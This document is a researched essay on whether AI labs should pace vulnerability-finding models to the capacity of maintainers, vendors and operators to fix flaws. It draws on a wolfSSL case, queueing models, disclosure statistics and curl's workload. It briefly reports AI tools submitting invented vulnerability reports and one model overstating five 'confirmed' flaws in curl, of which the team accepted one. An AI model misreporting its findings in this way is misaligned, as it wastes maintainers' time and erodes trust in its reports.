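# Should AI labs pace the release of vulnerability-finding models to the world's capacity to fix what they find?

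## How software flaws are found and fixed, and what could be paced

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Nearly all large programs contain vulnerabilities, and repairing one involves the person who finds it, someone else who maintains the code, and the thousands or millions of others who run it. These people mostly do not work for one another. Finding flaws used to be the scarce part of this process. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, that the customary rules for reporting flaws are based on this scarcity.

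AI models now find software flaws faster than many of the people responsible can check them, fix them and install the repairs. AI laboratories could hold such models back, or release them in stages, until those people can keep up. Whether they should depends on how a flaw gets from discovery to an installed repair, and one flaw from the spring of 2026 went through most of that process.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

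wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library: code that anyone may read, and that other programmers build into their products to secure connections. A company of the same name looks after it. Billions of devices use the library, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report that the AI laboratory published in May. Carmakers, aviation firms and electricity grids are among the users, according to Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now*.

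One of the library's jobs is to check certificates. When a device connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document that ties the site's name to its encryption key and is signed by an authority the device already trusts. The signature covers a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the certificate's contents, so changing the contents should invalidate the signature. In products that also supported certain other signature types, wolfSSL did not properly check that the digest had the right size and type, according to the flaw's entry in the international public list of known vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-5194 (wolfSSL, 2026). An attacker could forge a certificate and set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors.

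Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had built but not released to the public, found the flaw and wrote an exploit for it. The next step was triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and who must fix it. Anthropic's security team did the first round. For most of the findings it reviews, the company hires outside security firms, which reproduce the problem, reassess its severity and write a report for the people in charge of the code. Those people then do their own triage, since they decide what changes. In open-source software they are called maintainers, and many are volunteers. A vendor is an organisation that makes software and ships its updates. wolfSSL is both maintainer and vendor, and this is a favourable case because it has paid developers and its own test hardware.

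Anthropic logged the finding, sent it to wolfSSL and got an acknowledgement all on 26 March 2026, according to its public file on the flaw, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. It sent the report privately, with a suggested patch. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline. The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo. wolfSSL's developers agreed with the model's rating of the flaw as critical. They reserved a CVE number on 30 March and, according to the security company Wiz, merged a fix into the public code on 6 April. They released the fix in version 5.9.1 on 8 April, thirteen days after the report. Anthropic says serious bugs found by Mythos Preview take about two weeks to patch on average, but in May that average could cover only the patched bugs, which were a minority of those reported.

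Users need to know about a release before they can install it, so notices followed. wolfSSL said the release fixed 22 numbered vulnerabilities and recommended that everyone update. The CVE record went public on 9 April with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. On 13 April the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026) urged users and administrators to apply the update. The next day Solar Designer (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, posted the list of fixes to a public security mailing list. The post warned that many other changes in the release, which had no CVE number, might also matter for security. On 21 April the US cyber agency CISA added a note to the CVE record that reported no exploitation but rated the potential technical impact as "total".

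Installation is the last step and the hardest to observe. Operators, the organisations that run the software, must install its updates. A library adds a step, because whoever makes the router or the car has to build the new version into the product before its owner can install anything. The volunteers behind Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, packaged the repaired library for their development branches. But Debian's tracking page for the flaw, *CVE-2026-5194*, still lists the library as vulnerable in three stable releases, with the note "Minor issue". Red Hat, another Linux supplier, scored the same flaw 10 out of 10. These judgments can all be reasonable, since the danger depends on how each supplier's users use the library. But people at each step triage the flaw again, and any of them can decide to wait.

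### Why the same ability serves defence and attack

Lbath and colleagues divide the technical work into four tasks: discovering a flaw, validating it, writing a patch and validating the patch. They judge that attackers and defenders can both use three of the four, and that only patching is mainly defensive.

The overlap between attackers' and defenders' work is easiest to see in validation. A maintainer who receives a report wants proof that the flaw is real, and the most convincing proof is an input or procedure that triggers it, which may be a working exploit. When Mythos Preview built a method of forging certificates, it gave wolfSSL's developers the proof they needed to take the report seriously, but the same method was what a criminal would need to impersonate a bank. An attacker can go straight from there to the break-in, while the defender still has to get a patch written, tested,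 released and installed. So a model that makes discovery and validation easier speeds up most of an attacker's preparation but only the first part of a defender's work.

Even a patch can help attackers. Once wolfSSL had merged its fix on 6 April, anyone could compare the old code with the new and work out what had been wrong, two days before the release came out and long before most devices could have received it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix is public, and an N-day is one they use afterwards. Checking whether patches work helps attackers as well as defenders, presumably because an attacker gains from learning that a fix is incomplete. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

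Separate parties can also find the same flaw, which is known as rediscovery. This probably happened in this release. wolfSSL thanked researchers at the Korea Institute of Energy Technology for reporting two of the 22 vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-5295 and CVE-2026-5448, and Anthropic (2026) lists both among the findings on its disclosure dashboard. Both teams reported what they found, but another team with a similar tool might not have. In *How Claude Mythos Preview helped harden wolfSSL*, wolfSSL wrote that it tests its code with AI because "if we do not, a bad actor will."

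### What changed in 2026

Vulnerabilities have become much easier to find. On CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, language models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day before the wolfSSL release, and said that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering. By 22 May the company was saying that progress was limited by verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities rather than by finding them. Anthropic sells these models and benefits if they look powerful, but others also saw an increase. In a post explaining its rising CVE counts, wolfSSL (2026) described a shift from bogus AI reports, which peaked around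 mid-2025, to real ones. Its count of numbered vulnerabilities rose from 8 in version 5.8.4 to 15 in 5.9.0 and 22 in 5.9.1. Across all software, Lbath and colleagues found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but they found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack. wolfSSL thought that the rate of discovery in its own code was starting to taper off.

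### Three things a laboratory can pace

"Pacing" can refer to three separate decisions: when a capability becomes available and to whom, how fast findings go to the people who must fix them, and when the details become public.

Anthropic has paced access to Mythos Preview from the start. The model went first to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of large technology companies and other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to the programme's announcement page, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In October the company opened three tiers of access to its strongest models for security professionals who qualify. A lab can also share a model's findings without giving customers direct use of the model. In August, SecurityWeek reported that business customers could have the newer Mythos 5 scan code they owned and receive the findings, but could not use the model for anything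 else.

Labs can pace their reports of flaws separately from their model releases. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic undertakes to "pace our submissions to what maintainers can actually absorb". It tries to agree on a sustainable rate with a project before sending a large batch, but makes an exception for flaws that attackers are already using. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) also introduced a policy for reporting flaws in other people's software, separate from any decision about releasing a model. By May 2026 some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic could do so without restricting anyone's access to the model. However, slower reporting leaves a larger backlog of valid findings that somebody knows about and nobody has fixed.

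AI labs can send out reports of flaws faster while still restricting access to the models that find them. On 8 October Anthropic launched a free scanning service, described in its *OSS Scanner*. Projects that enrol receive reports straight from the company's strongest models, without needing access to the models themselves and with no human review first. Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The main maintainer of radare2, a program of over a million lines maintained as a hobby, enrolled. In *Myths in R2Land*, the maintainer, pancake (2026), describes receiving 372 reports by email at one in the morning about two weeks later, and found no false positives among them. The maintainer's employer allowed a couple of weeks of working time, and with the help of other AI models the maintainer fixed about 200 of the flaws in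 four days. Anthropic's suggested patches often needed reworking because they treated a symptom or left similar bugs in nearby code. Following up the 372 reports produced roughly 1,500 findings in total, including duplicates. The rate of repair was impressive, but it depended on an employer who allowed the time and a maintainer who had asked for the reports.

Publication can come well after a flaw is reported and patched. Anthropic told wolfSSL about the certificate flaw on the day it logged the finding, but held back its full technical analysis until 2 June, 55 days after the patch, to give users time to update. In the meantime, it could use a hash to show that it held the finding. A hash is a string of characters computed from a document. It reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone can check it against the document once the document is released. Nobody can do that yet for this flaw,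 because Anthropic is withholding the underlying text, which mentions other findings that remain secret.

Publication can also speed up on its own, and the laboratory does not always decide whether it does. In May, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic changed its terms so that Glasswing partners could share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards. The model itself stayed restricted. In October the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, went further and asked for all reports of low and medium severity to go straight into their public bug tracker, with no embargo. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, welcomed the change as a way to take some pressure off projects overwhelmed by reports.

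A laboratory can therefore slow its reports, its publications or access to its model independently. Slowing reports or publications affects only the flaws the laboratory has found itself. Outsiders who can use an equally capable model can still report, publish, sell or exploit their own findings at any speed. Only restricting access limits those outsiders, and it limits defenders as well as attackers. Slow reporting is also risky because the flaw stays open without the knowledge of the people who could fix it, and someone else may find it in the meantime.

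The central question is whether a laboratory whose model finds vulnerabilities cheaply should withhold that ability from wider use, or widen access in stages, until maintainers, vendors, operators and regulators can handle the valid findings that wider use would produce. Handling them means triaging the findings, then fixing the flaws and releasing and installing the fixes, as fast as new findings arrive. The other two kinds of pacing, of reports and of publications, also matter because a laboratory might use them to relieve much of the pressure on maintainers while still letting more defenders use the model.

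## What remediation capacity is and how a backlog forms

Remediation capacity is the number of valid findings that people can triage, fix, release and install in a given time. Each stage has its own capacity, and the slowest stage sets the total. Suppose the people responsible for a program can triage 30 valid reports a week, write 10 fixes, release 40 and install 20. They will close 10 flaws a week. If they add people to triage, they will still close 10 a week, and more confirmed flaws will be waiting for fixes.

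A slow stage of remediation doesn't necessarily have low capacity. Users may take months to install wolfSSL 5.9.1, but when they do, they get the fixes for all 22 numbered vulnerabilities at once. The wait would be about the same for two fixes or two hundred. Triage and repair are harder to do in batches because someone has to understand each flaw, so a surge of findings probably strains those stages first.

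Capacity is also tied to particular people, because a developer with spare time on one project usually doesn't know the code of another. A lab could therefore send fewer reports than the world's maintainers could handle in total and still overwhelm hundreds of small projects.

### A queueing model of the backlog

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) applies queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to this problem. It models one company's network, where findings become repair jobs for the company's own staff, but the basic equations fit an open-source project just as well.

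The model begins with a pool of U hidden flaws that nobody has found yet. Ordinary methods find a share λ of the pool in each unit of time, and λ depends on how hard people search, how well they search and how much of the system an attacker could reach. AI multiplies the speed of discovery by a factor k, which is at least 1. Only a fraction θ of the discoveries are actionable, meaning real and worth fixing. The number of actionable findings that arrive per unit of time, a, is then:

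a = θkλU

The backlog B grows by whatever arrives and shrinks by whatever the staff repair, which Faghani calls r:

dB/dt = a − r, where r = min(B, μ)

Here dB/dt is the speed at which the backlog changes, and μ is the repair capacity. The staff repair μ flaws per unit of time if that many are waiting, and otherwise they repair what there is. The backlog stays under control as long as a is less than μ. Solving for k gives the critical acceleration factor, the largest speed-up of discovery that the staff can absorb:

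k_crit = μ / (θλU)

Suppose a program has 400 hidden flaws, people find 1 percent of them a week, and half of those discoveries are actionable. Two actionable findings then arrive each week. If the team can repair ten a week, the critical factor is 5. A tool that makes discovery four times as fast brings in eight actionable findings a week, which the team can still repair. If the tool makes discovery eight times as fast, 16 arrive each week and the backlog starts growing by about six a week.

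Overload also makes triage worse. Faghani divides the number of arrivals by the number that people can triage, which gives the triage load L. Triage quality Q equals 1 while L is at most 1, and above that it falls:

Q = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1))

The constant γ sets how much overload lowers triage quality. If γ is 1 and twice as many findings arrive as people can triage, quality drops to one half. This drop represents an overloaded team leaving some dangerous flaws waiting behind harmless ones.

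The last piece is the exposure window, the time during which an attacker has a working exploit and the defender has no repair:

exposure window = max(0, T − δ/m)

T is the time from discovery to repair. An attacker without AI takes time δ to get from discovery to a reliable exploit, and AI makes the attacker m times as fast. If a repair takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20, the system is exposed for 10 days. If AI makes the attacker four times as fast, the exploit takes 5 days and the system is exposed for 25. A team that finishes the repair before the exploit is ready has no exposure. Faghani adds up the exposure times of every flaw in the backlog, giving more weight to flaws that are easy to exploit or are in important systems, and divides the total by Q, the quality of triage, so halving Q doubles the exposure.

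This sum covers only known flaws, so the model assumes that attackers never exploit a flaw defenders haven't found. Discovery therefore does harm in the model and brings no benefit. In reality, the main reason to look for flaws is that attackers may find them first. People who oppose pacing base much of their argument on that possibility, so the model can show how a backlog forms but not whether faster discovery is harmful on balance.

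Faghani also simulated networks of 260 linked systems, with k between 1 and 10. Backlog and risk both rose with k. The inputs did not come from any real organisation, and Faghani presents the results as a check on how the model behaves, not a measurement of real break-ins.

Segmentation means dividing a network so that a break-in spreads less easily. In Faghani's simulations of a network dominated by a few well-connected hubs, with discovery eight times as fast as normal, it lowered risk less than faster repair did. The risk score was 0.657 when Faghani doubled repair capacity, 0.828 when segmentation weakened the links between systems by 60 percent, and 0.623 with both, so segmentation added little to faster repair. These results don't match Faghani's claim in the abstract that segmentation can limit the spread of a compromise in such networks more effectively than faster repair alone.

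The model's equations seem to explain this result. A system with a larger backlog is easier to infect from a neighbour, and Faghani sets this susceptibility at 1 − e^(−0.55B), where B is the backlog. The average backlog per system was 0.88 with segmentation alone and 0.33 with doubled repair capacity. At those averages, faster repair lowers susceptibility from about 0.38 to 0.17, which hinders the spread nearly as much as segmentation's 60 percent cut in links. Faster repair also closes direct ways into the systems. However, the sizes of the two measures are arbitrary, so a company can't use this comparison to decide which one to pay for.

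### Reports and patches on Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard has counts for several of these stages, covering flaws that Claude models found in open-source software. Anthropic reported the following counts on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
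| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Findings are piling up in at least three places. Most candidates have not had a human review, and Anthropic says this step limits the rate of disclosure. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage, so an unknown share will turn out not to be real vulnerabilities. A second backlog forms between confirmation and reporting. The firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of those reached maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or bugs that someone had already reported, but Anthropic also says it has not yet reported many confirmed bugs because of "capacity limitations". The third backlog is the 4,458 reports that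 maintainers have received but, as far as Anthropic knows, have not patched.

The backlog of unpatched reports nearly tripled in 164 days, from 1,499 on 22 May to 4,458 on 2 November. By the first date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97. By the second, it had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629. Anthropic therefore added about 21 reports a day while maintainers patched about 3.2, so in Faghani's terms, a was more than six times r. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need about 3.8 years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

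The 3.8-year figure is only a rough guide. In May, Anthropic described the findings as the work of Mythos Preview, but the November totals include other Claude models. Anthropic also removed many duplicates and some withdrawn findings from the November totals, which made them lower than October's. If the May total contained duplicates too, the number of new reports since then was higher than the difference between the two totals.

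The reports that Anthropic sent directly may include false positives. The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the reports they reviewed, and radare2's maintainer found no false positives in an unreviewed batch, so invalid reports probably account for only a small part of the backlog. Lbath and colleagues split the November figures and found that maintainers had fixed about a quarter of the reports that a firm had reviewed (464 of 1,871) and 5 percent of those sent directly. Even without the direct reports, about 1,400 reviewed reports still have no patch. Clearing them would take more than a year at the current rate, even if maintainers fixed nothing else on the list.

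The number of unpatched reports makes the backlog look worse than it is. Some of the reports describe real bugs that no one will ever fix. A maintainer may decide that a bug is outside what the project promises to protect against, or that it sits in code users hardly ever reach. Anthropic also counts only the patches it knows of, so it can miss some. Some delay is normal too. If 21 reports arrived each day and maintainers fixed each one exactly 90 days after receiving it, a common disclosure deadline, about 1,900 reports would be open at any time.

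Other omissions make progress on fixing flaws look better than it is. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix is out, but warns that many users may not have installed it. Its backlog of unpatched reports also leaves out confirmed findings it has not yet sent to maintainers, so a maintainer who catches up may soon receive more.

The biggest uncertainty is whether 3.2 patches a day measures maintainers' capacity. It is the number of patches they made, and they might make more if they had more time or help, or thought the reports more urgent. The radare2 maintainer alone averaged about 50 fixes a day over four days, roughly fifteen times the combined daily average for all 680 projects. Few maintainers could do this, and nobody could keep it up for long, but it suggests that repair capacity can rise a great deal within days when someone provides the time. A lab that waits for capacity to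 catch up would therefore need to know whether anyone is adding to it.

### Whether the flaws run out

A backlog might be temporary. AI may be uncovering decades of old mistakes at once, and the reports may slow down once people have dealt with them. Or programmers may add new flaws so quickly that the reports never stop. Faghani calls these two possibilities a "transient shock" and a "persistent arrival floor", and covers both in one equation for the pool of hidden flaws:

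dU/dt = η − d − χ

Programmers add η new flaws per unit of time. Searchers discover d of them, where d = kλU. Another χ disappear unreported, for example when a developer deletes old code.

If programmers add no new flaws, the pool drains. In the invented example above, the tool that makes discovery eight times as fast brings in 16 actionable findings a week at first. The pool shrinks by 8 percent a week, so after about six weeks fewer than ten findings arrive each week and the team begins to reduce the backlog.

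If programmers keep adding flaws, the pool settles at the size where discoveries and other removals balance the additions. Arrivals then equal θ(η − χ), which does not depend on k. Suppose programmers add 30 flaws a week, none leave the pool except by discovery, and half are actionable. In the long run, 15 actionable findings arrive each week regardless of the tool's speed, which is more than the team can repair. A slower tool takes longer to reach that rate and leaves more hidden flaws in the code.

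If the old flaws are a one-time stock, a lab can release its model gradually to keep flaws from being found faster than they can be fixed until the stock is gone. If new flaws alone exceed repair capacity, gradual release only postpones the overload, and preventing it would require more repair capacity or better code.

Long before AI could find flaws, researchers debated how much repairing them would hinder attackers. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2014) framed the question as whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. Each repair removes a flaw an attacker might well have used if flaws are sparse, but hardly slows the attacker down if they are plentiful, because attackers and defenders will mostly find different ones. Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, so two people searching at the same time would often find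 the same one. For example, the Heartbleed flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, checked whether people found fewer flaws each quarter after an operating system's release, which would suggest that the supply was running out. He counted the flaws found in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and none of the four showed a statistically significant decline. Rescorla concluded that the rate of discovery might well be constant over long periods, in which case there was little reason to think that finding and publishing flaws made anyone safer. But three of the four fitted trends did point downwards, and the samples were so small, from 39 flaws for FreeBSD to 111 for Windows NT, that he could easily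 have missed a slow decline.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) responded with better data on a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first. Ozment and Schechter traced each flaw through the history of the source code to find out when it had entered. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already present in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell significantly, from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, but the decline was slow. Half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to come to light, and Ozment and Schechter estimated that about a third of all the old flaws were still undiscovered at the end. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment likewise says, in a note on an earlier paper, that the larger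 data set shows a later and slower depletion than the first estimate. The other 53 flaws in the OpenBSD study had come in with newer code, so new flaws were being added while old ones were being found.

Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that counting reports can't show whether flaws are scarce or too few people are looking for them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found a similar problem when they studied fixes in the Mozilla and Apache projects. For Mozilla and the Tomcat web server, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so fewer fixes in a given year might mean a safer program or just a smaller team.

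Firefox's history also shows that a decline in discoveries can be mistaken for a shortage of flaws. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data, up to 2020. It found that both programs became less vulnerable with time, although newer code was not necessarily more secure. Then in 2026 Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox (Schneier 2026, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*). People had been running low on flaws that their existing methods could find, but a new method could find many more, and a later model may do the same.

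So far, the public records for 2026 don't show the supply of bugs running out. The number of new CVE records per month nearly quadrupled between January and October, according to Lbath and colleagues. Where a bug's age is known, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October as in 2025. The age is known for most Linux kernel records but for only 2 or 3 percent of the rest. Reports of old bugs would also rise early on even if the stock were finite, because people sweeping through it would find many at first.

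Some practitioners cited by Lbath and colleagues expect the surge to end once AI has gone through existing code, while others argue that fixing bugs one by one will never eliminate them all. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* supports the first view. Advanced models found several hundred bugs in Firefox but one 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, and the paper argues that they should have found far more in OpenBSD if the supply were endless. wolfSSL's impression that discoveries in its own code are tapering off also fits this view. But OpenBSD and wolfSSL are both well maintained, so they are weak evidence about other projects.

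*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay, suggests a way to reconcile the older findings with the new ones. It argues that serious flaws have always been abundant, but that human labour was so scarce that attackers and defenders found only a few of them. AI lets both sides search much more thoroughly, so a number of flaws that is large for human searchers can be small for machines. Presumably the two sides will then find the same flaws more often, and each repair will take more away from attackers. The essay expects this to favour defence eventually, after a rough 2026 and 2027 in which patches reach users too slowly.

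Even a temporary surge in discoveries could last for years. Lbath and colleagues describe a scenario, based partly on what happened after earlier audits and automated testing tools, in which the discovery rate peaks and then halves every 10 to 24 months. If it halved every 24 months, a quarter of the peak rate would remain after four years. New code could prolong the surge. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, calls the number of remaining flaws an open question and expects AI to clear up the obvious ones first, but he also warns that software written by AI is generally full of vulnerabilities. So carefully maintained programs will probably have fewer old flaws, while η may rise elsewhere.

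Schneier notes that much of the software in connected devices has no dedicated security team, and that some of it can't be patched. For software that can't be patched, μ and the critical acceleration factor are both zero, however many flaws are left. Every valid finding stays in the backlog until someone replaces the device or takes it offline, and no pace of release is slow enough to let repairs catch up.

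## Maintainers' workload and burnout

The capacity to repair maintained software depends mostly on how many hours a few people, often volunteers, can give it. A lab that wants to pace its releases to that capacity would need to know how close these people are to quitting. The evidence comes from surveys and from a few projects that describe their workload publicly.

### What surveys of maintainers found

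The most quoted figures come from Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers. It surveyed hundreds of maintainers in late 2022, according to Grams, in *Maintainer burnout is real*. Of those who answered, 22 percent had quit maintaining one of their projects and another 36 percent had considered it. The main reasons, according to Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, were competing demands from life and work (54 percent), loss of interest (51 percent) and burnout (44 percent). Thirty-eight percent said they earned too little for the work to be worthwhile, up from 32 percent in the previous survey. In a 2023 talk, *Do you know what your open source software maintainers are thinking?*, Arnow put the share of maintainers who call themselves unpaid hobbyists at 60 percent. More than half of the 2022 survey's respondents had therefore quit a project or considered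 it before AI models could find vulnerabilities in bulk.

Funding varies greatly among the foundations that host open-source projects. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports that in 2024 the Linux Foundation took in about $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsorship, took in about $2.4 million. These figures don't show what maintainers earn, but a lab can't judge one project's capacity from another's.

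Miranda Heath, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied burnout among maintainers by reviewing academic research, analysing 57 pieces of community material and talking to seven developers, some of whom had burned out, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*. The software company Sentry paid for the study. *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes* quotes her six causes of burnout, which include difficulty getting paid, workload, toxic behaviour in the community and an excessive sense of responsibility. It also repeats from her report that 60 percent of maintainers work unpaid, 60 percent have quit or considered quitting, and 44 percent cite burnout. These numbers are so close to Tidelift's that they probably come from its surveys, so they aren't independent confirmation.

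In her talk *Burnout in open source a structural problem we can fix together*, Heath describes burnout as an imbalance between what drains people's energy (complicated work, heavy responsibility and unclear expectations) and what restores it (fair pay, social support, enjoyment and freedom to choose what to work on). A stream of urgent security reports probably worsens this imbalance by adding responsibility and crowding out the work maintainers would have chosen.

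The newest surveys mostly asked people other than maintainers. In summer 2026 the Linux Foundation's researchers surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. According to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), 83 percent were concerned about the extra maintenance that comes with a high volume of updates, and 44 percent felt prepared for it. The chief executive of ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors, wrote that summary. OSI's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026) covers more than 700 survey responses from organisations that use open-source software. In an undated survey of the open-source community, described in Intel's *Maintainer Burnout is a Problem*, 45 percent named maintainer burnout as their top challenge, but that figure doesn't show how many were burned out themselves.

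There is no list of all maintainers, so researchers can't survey a random sample of them. People who have left open source altogether won't answer a maintainer survey, and exhausted maintainers may not find the time, while those with a grievance may be more likely than most to respond. Maintainers who quit one project may also be doing so to concentrate on another. The surveys are decent evidence that strain was widespread before 2026, but a lab can't use them to work out how much repair capacity burnout has removed, or whether AI reports have made burnout worse.

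### curl, from invented reports to real ones

The best-documented case is curl, the data-transfer tool whose October policy change came up earlier. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, and its developers estimate that it has thirty billion installations. No company owns the project. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has worked on it full-time since 2019, typically for 50 hours a week. Companies that buy support contracts make this possible (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*), so curl is much better resourced than the typical volunteer project.

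curl paid rewards for valid vulnerability reports. Six years into the scheme, Stenberg counted 520 reports, of which 78 were confirmed vulnerabilities, 104 described bugs with no security effect and 11 were "AI slop", meaning reports that a language model had made up. By September 2025, three or four reports were arriving each week. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a team of seven experienced maintainers who handled these reports, each of which took hours to several days to assess.

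Invented reports were more of a nuisance by the end of that year. In his regular *Daniel's week* email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg counted six reports in a week, of which two were plainly made up and one was real. In his 27 December email, he reported nine more, again with one confirmed, and said that some had taken substantial time to debunk. But AI was already useful to skilled users. According to his 17 October email, the team had worked through 809 possible problems found by two AI security tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15 percent.

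curl stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send rubbish. It also moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports, to the code-hosting site GitHub. Only eight reports arrived that month, with one real vulnerability among them, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 27 February 2026. But GitHub suited the team badly, and new reports came in as soon as it went back to HackerOne. The change of platform may therefore explain much of the lull.

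Then, around March, the reports became good, according to Stenberg. He writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. In his *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026, he wrote that 18 reports had arrived within 24 hours on one Thursday that month, which was two months' worth at the rate of two years earlier. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day on average, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them. He wrote that a growing list of possible security problems "takes a mental toll", and that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours.

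This surge began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic restricted access to that model, so most of the reports must have come from people using other models. Restricting Mythos could not have prevented curl's overload, although wider access might have made it worse. In May, someone with access to Mythos scanned curl, and the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team accepted one, of low severity, and Stenberg concluded that the hype had been primarily marketing. Earlier AI tools had already led to two or three hundred bug fixes in curl, so the easier bugs were gone. In September, a researcher at Anthropic using the company's scanner found a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The team rated it "high", the first curl flaw to get that rating since 2023.

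### A month without reports

In July 2026 curl refused all vulnerability reports except those from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg called this the "summer of bliss". The pause was in effect an experiment in cutting reports to zero, and the maintainers felt better within days. They reviewed features that had been waiting, improved the documentation and took holidays. In Heath's terms, they got back their freedom to choose. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He had thought worried companies might buy support contracts to keep their access during the break, but none did.

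The team expected a pile of saved-up reports in August, but it didn't come. Stenberg (2026) reports that seven arrived in the first week, and that one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. Some finders may have lost interest or saved their reports for later. Stenberg was also on other projects' security teams and saw no real slowdown there. He acknowledged that nobody could yet know whether attackers had taken advantage of the month. The pause is therefore good evidence that a break helps maintainers, but it provides little evidence about the risk to users.

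The break didn't last. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 13 September 2026 describes how he finally cleared the inbox and wrote advisories for thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities, after which "the next wave hit" and left half a dozen new reports to assess. His 18 September email reports that 20 vulnerabilities were waiting for publication, on top of the 45 that curl had already published that year. In May, the team had forecast 55 for the whole of 2026. A week after the second email, the queue had grown to 22, and Stenberg doubted that the team could manage many more in one release cycle.

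The curl release on 14 October covered 24 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg then prepared 55 separate patches for three older versions. Soon afterwards, about ten new reports a day arrived for several days, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026. The team responded by moving minor flaws into its public bug tracker. Stenberg (2026) announced the change in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, which described all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded and said that the project had to act "to survive".

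Faghani models repair capacity, μ, as a fixed number. At curl, capacity rose under pressure. By 18 November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to early May. Some of the increase came from longer hours, which Stenberg said in May he might soon have to cut. Overload could therefore raise capacity for a few months and lower it afterwards, but the evidence for the later drop is thin. In his *Daniel's week* email of 16 October 2026, Stenberg mentioned that one member had left curl's security team and that the maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library curl can use, will stop work on it in April 2027. The email doesn't link either departure to AI reports.

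### Why better reports take longer

In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg showed an invented report whose supposedly faulty function did not exist and whose crash did not happen. A maintainer can quickly close such a report by looking up the function, although a long, plausible text may hide the mistake for a while.

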